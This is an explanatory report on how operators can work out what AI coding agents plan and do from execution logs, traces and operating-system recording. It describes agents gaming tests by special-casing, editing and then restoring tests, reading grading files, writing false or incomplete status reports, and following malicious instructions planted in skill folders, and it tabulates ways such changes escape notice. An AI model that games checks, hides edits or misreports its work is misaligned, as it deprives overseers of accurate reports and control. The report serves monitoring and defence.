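# Observing What AI Agents Plan and Do from Their Execution Logs

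## The agent, its plan and the records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. It may run commands on a computer, edit files or search the web. One instruction can set off dozens or hundreds of actions, and the agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does, rarely watches each one. To learn what happened, the operator reads the execution log, which is the stored record of a run, regardless of who or what recorded it. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from instruction to finish.

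Engineers have read the logs of ordinary software for decades, and they can also read the program to work out in advance which steps it can take. An agent's steps come from a model that nobody can read in that way, and they differ from run to run. Operators therefore use the log to work out both what the agent did and what it was trying to do. The log usually holds several records from different sources, including the agent itself, and these records can disagree. How much an operator can conclude depends on which records they have.

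### The loop

A language model on its own produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, passes its actions to tools and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's instruction and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies with a message to the user and requests no further calls.

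Anthropic's developer documentation gives a short example in which a user instructs the model to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. The model first outputs a request to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. The model then reads the program file and the test file, edits the program, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its last output is a sentence telling the user that the tests pass.

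Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, give a compact notation for this. Let $g$ be the goal, $a_t$ the action at step $t$, and $o_t$ the observation that comes back after it, with $o_0$ for whatever the agent observes at the start. Let $r_t$ be the reasoning the model wrote at step $t$, if anyone recorded it. The record up to step $t$ is then

$$\tau_{\leq t} = (o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_t, a_t, o_t))$$

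and a second formula expresses how the agent chooses what to do next:

$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, \tau_{\leq t}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, which gives each possible next action a probability given the goal and the record so far. The agent samples its next action from these probabilities, so two runs with identical records up to step $t$ can differ at the next step. In the auth.ts case, $a_1$ is the command that runs the tests and $o_1$ is the list of three failures. The trajectory is the harness's ordered record of these steps. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) uses almost the same formulas but omits $r_t$, and many real logs omit it too.

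The second formula treats the whole record as available to the model at every step, but real models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation nears that limit, the harness compacts it. Anthropic's version replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the run. Codex, as Bolin explains, substitutes a shorter list that includes an encrypted item. The stored log may therefore contain instructions that the prompt no longer did. An operator who explains step 200 by an instruction given at step 3 is assuming that the instruction was still in the prompt.

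### Five kinds of evidence

Operators can easily confuse five things: what the agent said it would do, what it wrote while reasoning, what it asked the harness to do, what changed in the world, and what it told the operator afterwards.

The declared plan is the list of steps that an agent states, before or during a run, that it will take. Codex gives the model a planning tool, update_plan, and each use of it is logged like any other tool call. Anthropic's software has comparable task-tracking tools, though for some models the developer must opt in. A log may therefore lack a plan only because of a setting. The model writes the plan itself, and nothing in the loop forces it to list every step or to follow the list.

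The model also writes a chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before it acts or answers, but the company that serves the model decides how much of it the operator receives. Codex receives a summary and an encrypted block. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran three of Anthropic's Claude models as coding agents and kept a signed log of every tool call, but the log contains no reasoning because Anthropic's interface omits it by default. Even the full text would not establish what the agent did. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) labelled 120 trajectories from three program-repair agents by hand and found that between 1.4% and 3.7% of actions, depending on the agent, did not match the thought just before them. In one run, the agent had a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead, and the resulting confusion lasted about thirty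 more steps. These agents were from an earlier generation, and current ones may well make this mistake less often. Whether written reasoning reveals a model's real reasons is a harder question about how to read stated plans.

The model writes each requested action, $a_t$ in the notation, and the harness logs it. A log of these requests may list commands that never ran or that ran in another form. Anthropic's software, for example, lets operators install hooks, small programs that intercept a tool call and can block or modify it before it runs. A request also may not show everything its command does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an agent runs a helper script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them, the trajectory contains one command. It doesn't contain the files the script read or the hosts it contacted.

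An action's effects include the files it changes, the programs it starts and the data it sends. The observation $o_t$ contains only the effects that the tool reported to the model. To see the rest, an operator needs boundary recording, which is recording from outside the agent, for example at the operating system or the network. Bühler and colleagues built a system that does this by capturing network traffic and system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file or starts another program. It captures these events whether the agent acted directly or through a script. It does not record why the agent acted, since a list of opened files is the same whatever the reason for opening them. A recorder on the agent's machine also cannot capture what a remote service does with a request.

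The last record is the status report, in which the agent tells its operator about progress, results and problems. In Codex, every turn of the conversation ends with a message to the user, though Bolin notes that the main product is often the code the agent changed. Busy operators read the message first and sometimes read nothing else. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In one case from the same collection of sessions, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to execute, and the user got the same errors after a restart.

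The model writes the declared plan, the chain of thought and the status report. Agreement among them shows that the model's account is consistent, but does not independently confirm it.

### A failing test

The differences are easier to see in an example based on a task from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025). A function counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by $k$ and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with $k = 3$, the answer is 2, because only 12 and 18 meet both conditions. Suppose a faulty version returns 3. It fails its test, a short piece of code that runs part of a program and compares the result with an expected value, in this case 2. The operator then tells a coding agent to fix the problem.

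The agent can make the test pass either by repairing the counting rule or by changing the test's expected value from 2 to 3. The final test run returns the same observation in both cases, and the status report contains the same sentence, "the test now passes." The operator needs other evidence to tell which change the agent made.

| Record | Who produces it | What would give away an altered test | How the alteration could stay hidden |
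|---|---|---|---|
| Declared plan | The model | A step such as "update the expected value" | There is no plan, or its only step is "make the test pass" |
| Chain of thought | The model; its provider controls how much the operator receives | Reasoning about changing the test | The provider withholds or summarises the text |
| Actions requested | The model writes them, the harness logs them | An edit that names the test file | A script makes the edit, and the log holds only the command that started it |
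| Effects | The operating system, file comparisons, network records | A change in the test file | The agent restores the file before anyone compares versions |
| Status report | The model | An admission | The report mentions only that the test passes |

The agent's third option is special-casing, which means adding a line to the program that returns 2 for exactly these inputs and leaving the counting rule broken. A check for edited tests will miss this because the test file is unchanged, so someone has to read the change to the program.

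Agents do take these shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues altered tests to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. Besides editing tests and special-casing, some agents redefined what counts as "equal" in the comparison, and others counted calls to the function so that it could return different answers for the same input. Ghosh gave current models tasks of this kind in late 2026. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, every time by special-casing.

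In three further-reaching cases, Sonnet rewrote the impossible line of the test so that it would pass, ran the tests, and put the original line back in its next call. The edit appears only in the log of tool calls, not in the files at the end of those runs. Ghosh concedes that the claim that no shortcut had involved an edited test held for the final files but not for the run. An operator who only compares files before and after a run can miss changes that the agent made and then reversed.

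The status report was informative in the same experiments, but the models wrote one only when the experimenter asked, because Ghosh's setup ended each run as soon as the tests passed. When asked, the models named the special case in all 55 shortcut runs of the first main study. Sonnet and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 never mentioned it in the text they wrote unprompted during their 52 shortcut runs. The request invited candour by asking for anything the user should know. Because these tasks had no honest solution, the figures can't be used to estimate how often an agent cheats on a test it could have passed properly.

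### Why there is often no plan to inspect

The loop has no stage in which the agent draws up a full plan before acting, so an operator does not always have a plan to compare with the agent's actions. In the formula for $a_{t+1}$, the next action depends on the goal and the record so far, and the newest part of that record is a result the model did not have one step earlier.

In the trajectories that Bouzenia and Pradel labelled, the agent's next thought either followed from the latest result or refined an idea in light of it in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the agent. In 37 of 40 runs of one agent and 34 of 40 runs of another, at least one thought changed direction from the thought before it. One agent spent six steps reading the code behind a reported fault and switched to reproducing the fault at the seventh, so a plan written at step 1 would have been out of date by then.

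The instructions supplied with a task can't replace the missing plan, because the agent may reach its answer another way. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to find the invented entries in a bibliography. Its instructions were to look up each entry in Google Scholar and several other databases. One database returned only loose matches for the suspect entries, a web search yielded no usable titles, and the script for Google Scholar would not run because a component was missing. The agent answered anyway, based on odd-looking identifiers in three entries and the lack of a good match. The answer was right and passed all nine checks.

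Some revisions leave no written trace. Duan and colleagues examined 725 errors from which agents recovered without help. In 172 of them, the annotators found no point where the agent acknowledged the error or made an identifiable attempt to correct it. In Ghosh's experiments, Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text while they worked, and in 16 of the 55 shortcut runs the special case was already in the first version of the program, before the agent had run any test. With the chain of thought withheld, such a log contains the decision but no statement of it. The operator can still ask which goal would best explain the actions, but the answer is an inference that needs its own evidence.

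### Seeing and stopping

From here on, observability means the degree to which someone can work out an agent's plans and actions from the available records. Engineers also use the term for a component of a system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, uses it for the part of the harness that makes a trajectory visible to developers, operators and the agent itself. Defining observability as a degree lets us ask how much of it a given set of records provides, and for which question.

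One can judge whether a record can answer a question by imagining two runs for which the answers differ and checking whether their records would differ too. For example, one agent might repair the counting function, while another first edits the test, runs it, restores it and then makes the same repair. An operator could tell these runs apart from the log of tool calls, but not from the final files alone. The files may still be enough to determine whether the final program is correct.

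*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. For example, a log might record the time, cost and duration of every call but omit the contents of the edits. Coverage, the share of an agent's actions that the available records contain, limits what an operator can work out. Within that limit, how much the operator can work out depends on whether the records include the details that distinguish one explanation from another.

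An operator can have the ability to stop an agent without the ability to observe it, or vice versa. Anthropic's software accepts a cap on the number of turns. In the auth.ts case, a cap of two would have ended the run before the agent edited anything, even if nobody read the log. A recorder at the operating system level can capture an upload in full without preventing it. One of Ghosh's runs had both protections, and they worked separately. The agent was running in a container with no network connection when something in the container, probably a package manager's automatic update check, tried to send two packets. The container blocked them. A language model that reviewed the run missed the attempt, and the operator knows of it only because a counter in the operating system's kernel registered the packets.

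## Choosing what to record and how long to keep it

If no program stores a detail while the agent is working, nobody can recover it afterward. The operator therefore has to decide how to set up recording before the run, and Wang and colleagues divide that decision into where to record, what to record, and how to record it.

The first part is about scope. A log of the whole run lets the operator tell which actions belonged to the same task. A log of single calls records each request to a model or a tool. A log of communication records exchanges between agents, or between an agent and an outside service. For the failing test in the previous section, the first two logs are enough. If the coding agent had handed the repair to a second agent, the operator would also need the handoff message to see whether the first agent had asked for a correct counting rule or only for a passing test.

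A log can record context (which agent acted, and in what state), inputs and results, timing and cost, reasoning, and permissions. Wang and colleagues define these categories strictly. If a log gives a command's start time and marks it as successful but omits the output, they do not count the result as recorded. They also do not count an agent's name as a record of its permissions.

The operator can put recording code inside the harness or intercept the agent's traffic from outside. Code inside the harness has direct access to the agent's name, the current step and the text of each message, but it takes work to write and maintain. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the records software emits. According to its *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), developers must find places in each agent framework's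 code to attach the recorder, translate the framework's operations into standard terms, test the result, and repeat the work when the framework changes. The project has begun testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. Some operators can skip the work because their supplier has done it. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic added an export for agent traces in October.

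Interception needs no change to the agent's code. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of an interception tool in October. It attaches to running Linux programs and captures request rates, errors, delays and the connections between services. An operator can learn from these data that a program contacted a server and how long the reply took, but has to work out separately which agent and step caused the contact. AgentSight, a system in the survey by Wang and colleagues, applies the same approach to agents by capturing, from outside the application, both their exchanges with the model and their effects on the operating system.

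### The failing-test run as a trace

A trace is a structured record of one run, or of one turn within it. It consists of spans, each of which is one timed operation with a link to the operation that called it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set the names. A span for a whole agent turn begins with invoke_agent, a call to a model usually with chat, and a tool call with execute_tool, each followed by the name of the agent, model or tool. Here is the failing-test run in that form, with invented names and durations:

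```
invoke_agent test-fixer            30.2 s
├── chat example-model              3.1 s
├── execute_tool run_command        2.2 s
├── chat example-model              4.0 s
├── execute_tool read_file          0.1 s
├── chat example-model             11.6 s
├── execute_tool edit_file          0.1 s
├── chat example-model              2.9 s
├── execute_tool run_command        2.1 s
└── chat example-model              3.9 s
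```

The agent runs the test, reads a file, edits a file, runs the test again and writes its status report. An operator can see from the tree that the model took longest just before the edit and that the agent ran something after it. But the tree would look the same whether the agent repaired the counting rule or changed the expected value from 2 to 3. To tell which it did, the operator needs the arguments of the edit_file call, which include the file name and the new text.

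Many recorders leave out tool arguments by default. Cloudflare, which hosts web applications and agents, documents several frameworks that produce traces on its platform. Its own framework, Think, omits messages and tool arguments by default, while another, Flue, stores both, and developers can change either setting. Two operators could therefore run the same agent on Cloudflare with tracing enabled, and only one could find out which file the agent edited.

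### Which fields are standard, and whether a plan has one

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* assigns every field a requirement level. In the text as it stood in April 2026, the levels for a span covering an agent's turn included these:

| What the operator wants to know | Field | Level |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of operation was this? | gen_ai.operation.name | Required |
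| Which agent ran, and in which conversation? | gen_ai.agent.name, gen_ai.conversation.id | Required when available |
| Did it end in an error? | error.type | Required after an error |
| Which model replied? | gen_ai.response.model | Recommended |
| How much text went in and came out? | gen_ai.usage.input_tokens, gen_ai.usage.output_tokens | Recommended |
| What did the model read? | gen_ai.input.messages | Opt-in |

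A recorder can follow the conventions in full and still store none of the text. According to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026), a release in the first half of the year added a count of reasoning tokens (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). An operator may therefore also know how much an agent reasoned without having the text of its reasoning.

OpenTelemetry gave all the fields specific to generative AI the status "Development", which means that they may still change. In June the project moved them to their own repository, and Boyu Wang (2026) found in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that it had made no official release there by 21 August. Version 1.37 replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, but OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing recorders not to switch versions by default. An operator with an old recorder and a new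 one can therefore have the same fact under two names, and a search for one name will miss, without warning, the runs recorded under the other.

The eight operations listed in the April text did not include planning. That month a developer, Krishnachaitanyakc (2026), proposed adding it in *Add semantic conventions for GenAI agent planning operation*, using the example of an agent that returns a wrong answer. If the agent planned badly, the operator should change the prompt, but if a tool returned stale data, the operator should fix the tool. In an ordinary trace, the first chat span might be a plan, some other reasoning or an attempt at an answer. A span named plan around that call would identify it as planning and show how long it took.

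By August, Boyu Wang was listing `plan` among the agent operations. A plan span records that planning happened and when. The proposal added no field for the plan's steps and left even a count of them for later, so the steps have to come from the model's output, which is stored only if the operator opts in. The proposal also limited the span to frameworks with an explicit planning stage, which the basic agent loop lacks. Codex's planning tool would most naturally appear as an ordinary tool call, `execute_tool update_plan`, with the steps in its arguments. An operator who leaves out arguments would then know that the agent had revised its plan four times, but not what any version contained.

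### AgentTrace's three kinds of record

OpenTelemetry's conventions define the names of the fields, but someone still has to write the code that fills them in. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a recorder for Python agents that captures three kinds of information.

Operational records show which of the agent's own functions ran, with what arguments, for how long, and whether they succeeded. Cognitive records cover exchanges with the model, including prompts, replies and any reasoning or plan that the recorder can extract from them. Contextual records cover traffic with outside systems such as databases and web services. In the failing-test run, the call to edit_file would be operational, and a passage of reasoning about whether to change the test would be cognitive. If the agent looked up documentation on the web, that request would be contextual.

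AgentTrace captures the first kind by replacing each public function of the agent with a wrapper. On each call, the wrapper logs a start event with a summary of the arguments and runs the original function. It then logs either a completion event, with the duration and a summary of the result, or an error event, and passes the result or error on so that the agent behaves as before. If the model's reply contains a marked reasoning section, the wrapper extracts it and logs it as a cognitive record. For contextual records, AgentTrace modifies common Python libraries for web requests and databases while the program is running. Every record has a timestamp, a trace identifier and a span identifier, so an operator can match a piece of reasoning with the function call that followed it and the resulting web request.

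The design leaves gaps in the record. An edit to the test and an edit to the program would look the same in a summary that holds only the number of arguments. If the provider withholds the reasoning, the wrapper finds no marked section and makes no cognitive record. A command that the agent starts as a separate program does not use the modified libraries, so its web requests go unrecorded. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low, but they do not report measuring it or testing how much of an agent's activity their recorder captures.

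They also made sure that a logging failure never stops the agent. Practitioners writing for the CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source infrastructure software, recommend the same. They advise collecting spans in memory and sending them in batches, so that an outage of the logging service may lose records but won't stop agents from working. This is the right choice for most businesses, but it means that a missing span could show either that the agent did nothing or that the record was lost. If an action must always be recorded, such as a payment, the harness can hold it until the log entry is safely stored.

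### Who authorised the action

Sixteen of the studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed are about logging. The systems in these studies commonly record inputs, outputs, timing and context, but fewer record reasoning or permissions. Links between agents are also often lost. For example, a log may describe what each of two agents did but omit which one asked the other to do it. Most of the systems record from inside the harness, and only a few also observe from outside. These are research systems, so the survey doesn't show how often commercial logs have the same gaps, but its explanation for the gaps applies to both. A recorder that is present when a call happens picks up the inputs and timing automatically, but to record a permission, the software has to deliberately expose it and someone has to attach it to the right action.

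Suppose the log of the failing-test run does include arguments, and they show that the agent edited the test file. The operator then knows what happened, but not why the edit went through. The instructions may have allowed changes to tests, a person may have clicked "approve" when the harness asked, a standing rule may have approved every edit in that folder, or nothing may have checked the edit at all. The edit_file span would be the same whether an employee decided to allow the edit or the harness lacked a safeguard.

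Tracing who authorised an action is harder when agents delegate. If a person instructs one agent, which instructs a second, which calls an outside service, the service may log only the second agent's credentials. The survey describes a system by Mishra and colleagues that put a shared gateway between the agents and the outside tools, and used it to link each action to the chain of delegation and the authorisation behind it. Cloudflare has a narrower feature, which records approval requests in a separate span called tool_approval. OpenTelemetry's April list had no such operation.

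A permission record should identify the person or rule that gave permission, the exact action permitted, and the time. The exact action matters because a harness can modify a command after the agent requests it, as Anthropic's hooks can, so the command a person approved may differ from the one that ran. The log should also include refusals, because a blocked request changes nothing and comparing files therefore won't reveal the attempt.

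### Storage for a thousand runs a day

The storage needed to keep everything depends less on the number of runs than on the fact that the harness sends the model the conversation so far with every call. The input field in OpenTelemetry's conventions holds that whole history, so a recorder that fills it in at each call stores the early messages repeatedly.

Let $n$ be the number of steps in a run and $c$ the amount of new text per step, counting the model's reply and the tool's result. Storing each piece of text once takes $nc$. Storing the full history with every call takes

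$$c(1 + 2 + \cdots + n) = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Take an operator with 1,000 runs a day, each of 50 steps with 8 kilobytes of new text per step. Each step has a model call and a tool call, which with the span for the whole run makes 101 spans, and let each span take 1 kilobyte before any text. Leaving out the fixed instructions and any compression, the totals are:

| What the operator keeps | One run | One day | 183 days |
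|---|---|---|---|
| Spans without text | 0.1 MB | 0.1 GB | 18 GB |
| Spans, with each message stored once | 0.5 MB | 0.5 GB | 92 GB |
| Spans, with the full history at every call | 10.3 MB | 10.3 GB | 1.9 TB |

The length of the run affects log size more than any other factor. If the log stores the full history with every call, a 500-step run would take about 1 gigabyte, roughly 100 times as much as a 50-step run, although in practice the harness would compact the conversation before it grew that long. Storing each message only once avoids this problem. The operator should then also record which messages were in the prompt for each call, because compaction may have removed some of them.

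Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that it would be impractically expensive for a bank to keep and process a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool call, but they give no storage figures. For the operator in the table, even the most wasteful method fills only one ordinary hard drive in six months. Recording spans is also cheap. Cloudflare's paid plan includes 20 million recorded events a month and charges $0.60 for each further million. A thousand runs a day produce about 3 million agent spans a month. Ten thousand runs a day would cost about $6 a month in extra fees, or somewhat more because Cloudflare also bills for spans outside the agent view. Srikumar and Nguyen's argument is stronger at a million runs a day, when the full history would reach 1.9 petabytes in six months. They also point out that several companies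 hold parts of the record and do not share them, a problem that more storage would not solve.

### Secrets, personal data and what to give up

For a smaller operator, the stronger reason to record less is that the text may contain sensitive data. A coding agent may read a password when it opens a configuration file. If that happens at step 3 of a 50-step run and the recorder stores the full history in each prompt, the log will contain the password 48 times, once in the tool's result and once in each of the 47 later prompts. Customer names and addresses are copied in the same way. Anyone who can read the log can then see this data, even without access to the original file.

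The CNCF practitioners keep an append-only log, where programs can add entries but nobody can change old ones. They strip sensitive data from tool outputs before writing them to the log. This order matters because the protection that stops anyone from quietly rewriting the log also makes a recorded password hard to remove.

Redaction, sampling and shorter retention all reduce the risk, but each makes different questions impossible to answer. Redaction replaces a sensitive value with a marker. The operator can still follow the order of events, but if the log records only that the agent sent "[removed]" to an outside server, nobody can find out later whose data it was. Replacing each value with a code computed from it using a secret key partly solves this, because equal values get equal codes. An investigator could then see that the agent uploaded the same value at step 40 that it had read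 at step 3, without seeing the value itself.

With sampling, the operator records only some runs. Srikumar and Nguyen cite the precedent of network monitoring, where engineers may log one packet in every 1,000. This gives a good estimate of traffic volume, since any thousand packets are much like the next thousand, but it is likely to miss rare events. Suppose three of a day's 1,000 runs edit a test and then restore it, and the operator records one run in ten at random. The chance of recording at least one of the three is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. If a customer complains about one particular run, the chance that it was recorded is 10%.

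Choosing runs more carefully helps only up to a point. Some samplers decide when a span begins, and OpenTelemetry recommends making the operation, provider, model, and server address and port available by then for them to use. These samplers can't favour failed runs because nothing has failed yet. Others hold the whole run in memory and decide at the end, so they can keep every run that failed or cost too much. But they would be especially likely to discard a run in which the agent altered the test, because it finishes quickly and cheaply with all tests passing.

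Shorter retention keeps every run at first, then deletes each one at the same age. It works for problems that are found quickly, such as a failed deployment, but not for a leak that a customer discovers four months later. The operator can set different periods for different contents. In the example above, keeping the spans for 183 days and the text for 30 days would take about 30 gigabytes. After the first month, the operator could still show that an agent had edited a file on a given day, but could show which file only if the recorder had put the file's name in the span.

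| Measure | Still answerable | No longer answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | What the agent did, in what order | Which secret or whose data was involved |
| Sampling whole runs | How common a frequent behaviour is | What happened in a particular unrecorded run |
| Shorter retention | Any question about recent runs | Any question about older ones |

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording more where the stakes are higher, so that an agent checking loan applications gets a fuller log than one summarising meeting notes. This is sensible, but sorting agents by risk depends on being able to predict their failures, which is the same objection Srikumar and Nguyen raise to restricting agents instead of monitoring them. The meeting agent, for example, may be more dangerous than it looks if it can also send email. An operator can reduce the guesswork by sorting agents by what their tools and credentials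 allow them to do, rather than by their intended task.

### What EU law requires

The law limits this choice for some systems. The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those used to decide whether a person gets a job or a loan. A coding agent that repairs tests would normally fall outside this class. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep those logs for at least six months.

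The operator, as this report uses the term, will usually be a "deployer" under the Act. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must also keep the automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. The article also requires deployers to monitor the system in operation. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must report any serious incident to the provider immediately.

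None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the amendment took effect on 27 July and that the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which the Act lists in Annex III. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

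Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a deployer need not keep a chain of thought that the model's provider never released to it. The duties set a minimum retention period but don't list which fields to keep. Cloudflare deletes traces after three days on its free plan and seven on its paid one, so a deployer of a high-risk system who relied on its dashboard would have to export the logs to their own storage before then to meet the minimum period. Cloudflare may also cut long messages short, and it warns that its traces are not a complete record of a conversation.

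## Checking the agent's own log against an independent record

Even a complete trace records only what passed through the harness. If the agent ran a script, for example, the trace doesn't show which files the script read or which hosts (other computers on the network) it contacted. To fill such gaps and check the harness's log, the operator needs a second record from outside the harness and a way to compare the two.

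### A run that passed all nine tests

The bibliography task from the first section shows how much a trajectory can omit even when nobody is hiding anything. The agent correctly named three invented references and passed all nine tests, although none of the lookups in its instructions succeeded. Bühler and colleagues recorded this run from outside the agent with their system, AgentSpy, so two of its steps can be compared:

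| Step | In the trajectory | In the outside record |
|---|---|---|
| A short program searches for seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications | One action and the matches it printed | 35 connections to Crossref |
| The agent runs the supplied Google Scholar script | One command and an error message | The script opened its own file, contacted no host and opened none of the task's files |

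The outside record shows whether the script failed before or after it sent anything, which the operator could not tell from the error message alone.

The nine tests checked only whether the answer file had a valid format, named every invented entry and gave the right count, so an agent that guessed correctly would also have passed. The outside record contains no connection to Google Scholar or to PubMed, a medical database, which shows that the agent did not fully carry out its instructions. The instructions also said to check each reference by its DOI, a unique identifier for a publication, but the agent searched for titles instead. Bühler and colleagues found this in the trajectory. The outside record doesn't show it, because a title search and a DOI search both appear there as a connection to Crossref.

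### How boundary recording works

System calls go to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and a program can't use files, other programs or the network without them. A recorder at this boundary logs the calls. When an agent runs a script, the recording goes as follows:

1. The harness asks the kernel for a new process, which is a running program. The recorder logs the new process's number, its parent's number, and the program and arguments it runs.
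2. The recorder follows the new process and any process that it starts in turn. A script that launches another script therefore stays in view.
3. When one of these processes opens a file, the recorder logs the file's path and whether the process asked to read or write.
4. When a process connects to another computer, the recorder logs the numerical address. A separate recorder of network traffic supplies the host name that belongs to it.
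5. Each entry also gets a time and a result, so the operator can tell a successful request from a refused one.

AgentSpy does this inside a small virtual machine. It starts recording after the machine is set up and stops before collecting the results, so that neither step counts as the agent's behaviour. To keep the log manageable, it skips very frequent calls, including most calls on files that are already open. An operator can therefore learn that a program opened a file for reading, but not how much it read.

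The method depends on the kernel being uncompromised. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes another recorder of this kind, assumes that the agent has not gained control of the kernel, since an agent that had could switch the recorder off or feed it false events. Comparing files is a lighter alternative. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) combines two logs of the agent's actions with hashes of the files before and after each run. Comparing the hashes reveals every lasting change, but misses the reversed edits described earlier and any files that the agent only read.

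### What AgentSpy found behind passing tests

Bühler and colleagues ran AgentSpy on 77 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark in which each task comes with "skills", which are folders of written guidance and helper scripts. Three models released in July and August 2026 attempted each task three times in the Codex harness. In 88 of the 231 task-model pairs, all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports on those 88 pairs and judged how the agent had reached its answer.

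The two readers worked separately and disagreed on only two of the 88 combinations. They found activity unrelated to the task in 16 combinations (18%). In six of these (7% of all combinations), all with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent read the files used to grade it. In 15 combinations (17%), they judged that the agent had reached its result without using the supplied guidance, including two in which it had taken the result from the benchmark's scripted solution.

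The finding about grading files is the most serious, because a passing test means little if the agent read the test first. The other two categories are broad. A combination counted if any of its three runs showed the behaviour. "Unrelated activity" included the bibliography agent's searches on DuckDuckGo, which most people would call a reasonable attempt at the task. "Without guidance" included runs in which the agent read the main instruction file and ignored the rest of the folder. These figures are a good estimate of how often passing runs are worth reviewing, but not of how often agents misbehave.

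Reading 264 reports by hand takes time, so AgentSpy also computes how similar two runs are. For each type of resource (commands, files or hosts), let $x_r$ and $y_r$ be resource $r$'s shares of the total count in the first and the second run. Then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_r \min(x_r, y_r)}{\sum_r \max(x_r, y_r)}.$$

The result is 1 if both runs used identical resources in equal proportions, and 0 if they shared none. For example, one of the three bibliography runs with the model GLM-5.3 Flash made 145 connections to Crossref and 15 each to the databases OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Another made 125, 30 and 20. Both total 175, so the counts can be used in place of the shares, and the similarity is $(125 + 15 + 15)/(145 + 30 + 20)$, or 0.79. For commands, these two runs scored 0.67 against each other, but the third run, described above, scored only 0.36 against either, largely because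 it alone used a download program, 32 times. An operator can therefore use the measure to find the run worth reading, even though all three passed all nine tests. Across all tasks and models, sets of runs of one task were more similar than sets mixed with runs of another task in 92.2% of comparisons. This is a fairly easy test, because the other task was always the one whose guidance differed most.

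For security, AgentSpy checks individual system calls against fixed rules. The rules cover reading passwords and keys, changing files outside the agent's workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting hosts that are not on an approved list. In a separate experiment with an older model, the researchers planted malicious instructions in the skills, using one case of each of five kinds of attack. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy caught 14 of those 18. It missed all four backdoor runs, in which a script changed a setting inside the workspace, where the rules permit changes. The harm would have come later, when the agent used that setting to send code elsewhere.

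AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without an attack, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9% at the 95% confidence level. The evidence on how much AgentSpy slows agents down is weaker still. The researchers found no significant slowdown in twelve comparisons, each with ten monitored and ten unmonitored runs, but the agents' running times varied so much that only a large slowdown would have shown up. In eight of the comparisons, the monitored agent was faster, which can only be chance.

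### Matching system calls to the model's messages

System calls don't record why an agent acted. An agent that opens a grading file may be looking for the answers or only for the required format. When Bühler and colleagues could not tell what a run was for, they went back to the trajectory. An operator who wants to do this for thousands of events needs software that links each event to the message that led to it.

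*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reads the traffic between agent and model at the point where the agent's software encrypts and decrypts it. It links these messages to system calls by checking whether the process that made the call descends from the agent, whether the call came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's reply, and whether the reply and the call's arguments share text, such as a file name.

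Suppose the model in the failing-test example replies with a request to run fix.py, and 40 milliseconds later the harness starts Python with fix.py as its argument. Timing, file name and lineage all link the request to the new process. If the script then spends two seconds on calculations before opening the test file, the time window has closed and the test file's name never appeared in the reply, so only lineage is left. Lineage shows that the call to open the file came from the agent, and from that script if the recorder kept the whole process tree. If the model had started two scripts at once through the same long-running shell, lineage might not show which request was responsible.

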